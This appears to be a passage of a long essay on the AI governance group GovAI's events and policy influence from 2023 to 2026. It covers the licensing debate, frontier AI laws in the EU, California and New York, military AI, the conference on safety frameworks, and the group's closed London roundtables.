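Licensing was the most contested idea. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, answered the paper that month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee will end up restricting who may have the full model. Large companies would keep the most powerful systems, and everyone else would get limited access through a website, or none. Howard thought this concentration of power was itself dangerous and wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead.

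The paper acknowledged that regulation could protect established firms. Its own authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so readers could easily suspect large companies of writing rules to suit themselves. It proposed regulating only the small number of models with potentially severe dangers, leaving most start-ups and researchers alone. It also said that licences made sense only for the riskiest activities, when other methods looked inadequate, and that requiring them for the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden.

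That is a good answer for small firms working far behind the frontier, but a weaker one for a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier or anyone who wants to publish a frontier model openly. It also doesn't answer Howard's larger point, because the companies with the strongest models would still have them.

According to GovAI, witnesses before both houses of the US Congress cited the paper, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a Senate committee on 26 July, and so did the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article with the same main title as the paper, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) again called for strong oversight, reporting and risk management. Three governments have since passed laws that contain much of what the paper proposed.

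| | EU AI Act (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Developers must test the most capable models and reduce serious risks | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Similar to California |
| Visibility | Developers notify the European Commission of these models and report serious incidents | Developers report critical incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days | Developers report incidents within 72 hours |
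| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Licence needed | No | No | No |

New York's law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the number the paper had given as an example. The European threshold is a tenth of that.

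All three took up standards, visibility and penalties, but none took up licences, the part Howard had objected to most. The American laws are also weaker on standards than the paper's proposal, because they let each company largely write its own. It is hard to say how much of this is due to GovAI. GovAI reports that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI drew on its research and expertise, which is evidence about its papers and advice rather than the webinar. The webinar may have helped some people understand the proposal, but the citations in Congress were to the paper.

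GovAI's researchers later considered a limit of their own approach, which was that rules for a few frontier companies no longer contain the danger as training gets cheaper and more developers can reproduce what only those companies could do before. In 2024 they argued that society would also have to adapt by preparing defences against harmful uses it could not prevent.

### War and the spread of technology

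Three of the nine events dealt with military AI, as Michael Horowitz's 2019 talk had. Robert Trager, who led GovAI's work on international governance, hosted two of them. The first was the April 2022 discussion between Toner and Scharre, who had led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. At the second, in April 2023, Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations spoke about responsible military use of AI and autonomy. She had worked with Horowitz and GovAI staff on a survey of 524 machine learning researchers, which GovAI listed among its 2021 publications. Two months before her talk, the US government had issued a declaration of almost the same name, inviting other states to adopt common principles for military AI. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, which isn't binding.

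Scharre returned in January 2024 to talk with Anderljung. The webinar's title, "Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", was also the subtitle of his book *Four Battlegrounds*, which argued that countries compete over data, computing hardware, skilled people and the institutions that put AI to use. He has since warned of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which fighting becomes too fast and complex for people to follow. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said it might take several decades to get there.

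Jeffrey Ding's talk in December 2024 was about institutions, the last of Scharre's four battlegrounds. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argued that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which improve work in almost every industry but take decades to do so. He thought the country that gains most is the one that spreads the technology through its whole economy, even if someone else invented it. He was arguing against a common account in which a country rises by inventing something important, dominating the new industry and using the profits to overtake its rivals.

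He tested this on three industrial revolutions. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, the kind of new industry that should have put it ahead. But the United States pulled ahead, which Ding attributed to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American manufacturing. American colleges had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use the new methods. He made a similar argument about Britain in the first industrial revolution, giving more weight to the wide use of iron machinery than to the cotton industry. In the third case, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and parts of the chip industry in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argued that it never did because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

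On this view, a government that wants to gain from AI should worry less about which laboratory has the best model and more about whether hospitals, factories and small firms have people who can use one. Ding also thought that observers who judge China by its inventions overrate it, because it has been slower to spread new technology than to develop it. He had worked on the argument at GovAI, which listed an early version in its 2021 research. In another paper from that year, he and Dafoe made the related argument that general-purpose technologies change military power broadly but late, and partly by making the civilian economy more productive.

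The main objection is that AI may reward its inventor far more than electricity did. Philip Trammell had asked Altman in 2022 whether AI was more like the radio or the atomic bomb. Trammell said little would have changed if somebody other than Marconi had invented the radio a month sooner, but history would have been very different if the Nazis had been first to the atomic bomb. Altman answered that who developed AI mattered less in the short term, but would matter much more if someone built AGI.

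Ding's three cases can't settle this, because no earlier general-purpose technology could do the research needed to improve itself. If a country's AI can speed up its own development as much as Davidson's model allows, a lead of a few months could become very large before rivals can copy anything. Even then, the leading country wouldn't gain much power until the technology was in use in its factories, offices and armed forces, which was the slow part in Ding's cases.

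## Conference, roundtables and London events, 2024 to 2026

Less than three weeks before Ding's webinar, GovAI helped to run the Conference on Frontier AI Safety Commitments in California. The event was invitation-only, and the organisers mainly wanted employees of AI companies to attend. It was one of nine gatherings, excluding training and alumni events, that GovAI's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 describe individually. Most were small and aimed at people who make or carry out policy. GovAI expected to hold more of them after moving to London, where it wanted an office with room for seminars and roundtables.

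| Date | Event | Partner | What is public about who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2024 | Roundtable on computing power | Chatham House | People from "various sectors" |
| 24 June 2024 | Roundtable on Britain's role in international AI governance | Tony Blair Institute | A small group of policymakers and experts |
| 10 October 2024 | Workshop on the planned UK AI bill | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Nothing |
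| 21–22 November 2024 | Conference on Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK AI Security Institute | 100 people, and a list of invited organisations |
| 7 February 2025 | Paris reception on outside checks of safety frameworks | None named | Experts from universities and research organisations |
| 5 June 2025 | Opening of the London office | None named | Guests from academia, civil society, industry and government |
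| 31 July 2025 | Seminar on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | None named | Five named presenters |
| 11 September 2025 | Roundtable on Britain's position in AI | British Foreign Policy Group | 10–15 experts |
| 10 November 2025 | "Two Years Since Bletchley" | None named | Seven named speakers |

### The conference on safety frameworks

The conference built on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in which sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025.

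In a typical framework, the developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help with a cyberattack, and sets a threshold for each. It then tests its models for those abilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add stronger protection against theft or misuse before going further. According to the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, the companies also promised to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not sufficiently address its risks.

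GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) held the conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. A new network of government AI safety institutes was meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, so officials could attend both.

Most of what outsiders know about the guests comes from the answers to one person's two freedom-of-information requests. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to the first, officials said they mainly wanted company employees who were putting the commitments into practice, followed by researchers in related subjects such as risk modelling. The officials refused to name individuals, but the department's second *Response* (2024) listed more than 40 organisations. These included the EU AI Office, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute, and GovAI's largest funder at the time, Open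 Philanthropy. The officials released the list six weeks before the conference, so it is weak evidence of who attended.

The call for papers in AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* invited companies to present drafts of their frameworks for criticism. The organisers also wanted to know who should set thresholds, how to protect a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it), and which information companies should make public and which they should share only with governments.

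One question was whether thresholds should depend only on what a model can do. The same model may be fairly safe on a monitored website and much more dangerous if anyone can download it. A threshold based on risk accounts for this difference, unlike one based on ability, but somebody has to estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be, and outsiders will find that estimate harder to check.

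Participants presented 51 accepted papers. GovAI reported that the conference led to debate, "several areas of consensus" and directions for future work, but did not say what people had agreed on or disputed. AISI had intended to publish lightly edited proceedings with most of the submissions, but does not seem to have done so.

At least one related paper did. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, thanked the conference's participants and organisers for comments on earlier versions. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, pointed out that governments had until recently learned about a powerful new model from the company's own announcement. He proposed that companies disclose several things before they start training:

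- the expected dates, amount of computation and training data
- the location and size of the computing cluster, and how the company protects it
- the abilities and risks they expect, and how they will watch for surprises during training
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

Testers could then plan their work, and police, schools and cybersecurity agencies would have some warning.

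Officials could also check the figures against each other. Suppose a company plans to train for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 calculations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity. The total is about 3 × 10^26 calculations, three times the threshold California later adopted. If the company had declared a tenth of that, officials would have good reason to ask why. The check is limited because nearly all these figures would come from the company itself, although Belfield noted that satellite images often show how a large site gets its power.

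Belfield did not think the paperwork would be a burden, because companies already have the information and compiling it costs little next to a frontier training run. Secrecy is a harder problem, because training dates and computing power could reveal a company's costs and release plans to its competitors, and security details could help an attacker. He suggested giving the most sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as the company's home government. For dates, computation and data, he concluded only that somebody must weigh the drawbacks of disclosure against the benefits. An American executive order had required some reporting of this kind, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month Belfield's paper appeared.

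The conference's influence on the Paris summit is hard to trace. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London security think tank RUSI, describes giving companies a place to present and improve their frameworks as one of the original aims of the AI summits. The conference partly served that aim before the Paris summit. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), which appeared days before the summit, summarised current thinking on how to identify risks, reduce them and govern the whole process. The paper and the conference covered many of the same topics, but this doesn't show that one led to the other.

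According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and the number of signatories had grown to 20. Some of the frameworks date from as early as September 2023, so they can't be credited to the conference.

Publishing a framework was also an easy standard to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that many of the measures were voluntary, and that frameworks often failed to connect a model's abilities with the harm it might do. It cited research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights.

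A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). In March, GovAI published an analysis of the revised framework and called the revision the most significant so far.

### Chips, diplomacy and a missing bill

GovAI's earlier meetings in 2024 were smaller and closer to government. The roundtable with Chatham House in May followed two papers by GovAI researchers and others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argued that governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms. Officials can find large stocks of chips, count them and keep them from a particular buyer, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. The paper also warned that badly designed controls could invade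 privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. *Governing Through the Cloud* examined how companies that rent out computing power could act as intermediaries between regulators and the developers who use it.

Control over chips may weaken as training gets cheaper, but GovAI pointed out in a February 2024 analysis that falling costs also help the biggest investors in computing stay ahead. A government that watches the largest clusters would therefore see new dangers early but could lose control of older ones.

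The June roundtable took place ten days before the general election that brought Labour to power. The participants discussed what international AI governance should achieve and how Britain could help. GovAI did not publish their answers. That November, two weeks before the San Francisco conference, it set out its own views, arguing that the AI summit series needed a clear niche that included inviting companies and civil society.

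Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. On 10 October GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, held a workshop on the planned bill. The workshop covered the general possibilities first, then key issues in more detail.

Belfield still called the bill "forthcoming" in January 2025. Nearly two years later Britain had no such law, though the workshop may have improved the officials' plans. Business Quarter (2026), in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first, although a parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill. GovAI had kept working on the idea, and its researchers proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI that would work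 from broad principles in a 2025 report on the history of British AI policy.

### Paris and the London office

The San Francisco conference had left open who should check whether a company follows its own framework. GovAI invited academics and other researchers to discuss this at the Paris reception in February 2025, under the Chatham House Rule.

Jonas Freund, who leads GovAI's risk management team, surveyed experts on thresholds together with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The resulting *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) includes a warning that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, which is a good reason not to leave the checking to them. It also recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

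Later that year, GovAI researchers published a proposal for outside compliance reviews, which check whether a company has done what its framework requires but don't test the model itself. One weakness is that a company can comply perfectly with a poor framework. GovAI researchers also identified problems with policies that let a developer relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a similar model. If several companies have such a policy, one careless release could lead all of them to relax their safeguards.

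GovAI opened its London office with an evening reception in June and held its first documented seminar there on 31 July. Luca Righetti, then head of GovAI's work on threats from AI, presented research on forecasting how language models affect biological risk. The researchers asked subject experts and forecasters how growing AI abilities would change the risk of an epidemic. GovAI reported that models had already passed ability levels the experts had not expected until after 2030, which is a reason to treat the experts' other forecasts with caution.

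In a separate report that December, Righetti tried to estimate the risk implied by test results, using historical cases, expert judgement and rates of comparable events. He estimated that if AI gave substantially more people with a science degree the skills needed for an attack, the yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He estimated that this would cause an average of 12,000 additional deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six subject experts and five people with strong forecasting records reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty.

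These figures depend on AI helping people that much. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices and found that AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of laboratory tasks. The trial is evidence against a large effect from the models available at the time of the seminar, but it is much weaker evidence about the stronger models released since.

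Of the other presenters, Tegan McCaslin and Tom Reed spoke about strict standards for grading safety tests, and Matthew van der Merwe and John Halstead discussed how far frameworks for such risks should extend beyond threats from viruses. A framework that covers too little misses real dangers, but a very broad one could spread a company's testers too thinly.

In September GovAI held another event on British foreign policy, this time with the British Foreign Policy Group, a think tank. The participants debated partnerships with the United States, China and middle powers, and whether Britain could mediate between Washington and Beijing. A year later the United States announced its own two-way AI dialogue with China, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue makes a British mediator less necessary for now.

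"Two Years Since Bletchley", in November, had the most senior speakers of any documented London event. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, spoke alongside Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford also gave talks. A panel followed with Nitarshan Rajkumar of Anthropic, Marc Warner of the AI company Faculty, and Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser. Of the seven, GovAI introduced only Bommasani as a university researcher, whereas academics had dominated the early webinars.

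Among these guests, Leung had worked at GovAI during its Oxford years and Rajkumar had written papers with its researchers, so the event may have strengthened existing contacts more than it introduced officials to unfamiliar research. GovAI named the speakers and described the theme, but did not report what they said.

GovAI's documented activity for 2026 is mostly training. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) covers a group that worked with GovAI from January to April, and a larger Washington fellowship was planned for the summer. GovAI had been in contact with the hosts of the February summit in India, but its report for 2025 mentions no GovAI event there. GovAI usually describes its closed meetings in the annual report for the year, so any it held in 2026 may not become public until 2027.

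### Candour and the public record

Closed meetings suit the people GovAI most wants to reach, because a company employee can admit that a safety test doesn't work and an official can try out an idea that no minister has approved. Companies could bring unfinished frameworks to San Francisco, which few would have wanted to do in front of journalists. A detailed public discussion of biological threats or weak security could also help an attacker.

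But privacy can also make some things harder to say. Belfield noted that companies should face no competition-law problem when they give sensitive commercial information to governments or the public. Sharing it privately with selected competitors is riskier. The conference brought competitors together in private, so their lawyers may have told them to be careful there too.

If an official took a new position after the workshop on the AI bill, outsiders can't tell whether she heard a better argument, gave in to a company or had already decided. Some GovAI staff had also worked on loan at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so even the official might struggle to say which contact influenced her. Because GovAI published no list of participants, outsiders also can't check whether opponents of strict regulation, such as Jeremy Howard, were heard.

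People could use freedom-of-information law to learn about the conference only because a government body co-organised it. GovAI is not a public authority, so that law does not require it to disclose who attended its roundtables.

Other organisers have published records of their events. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) sets out the main points from each roundtable at Bletchley, and officials published it the same day. On the day of GovAI's Paris reception, AISI and the OECD held an expert session nearby, which the OECD announced in *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025). The OECD later published some of the arguments from the session in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, along with the names of participating organisations, including Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU AI Office.

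Under the Chatham House Rule, GovAI could have published the arguments made at its roundtables, but not the names of the organisations that made them. A page of unattributed points after each roundtable would have made participants only slightly less candid. Readers could then have compared the arguments with the policies that followed, though the page would not have shown who had influenced whom.
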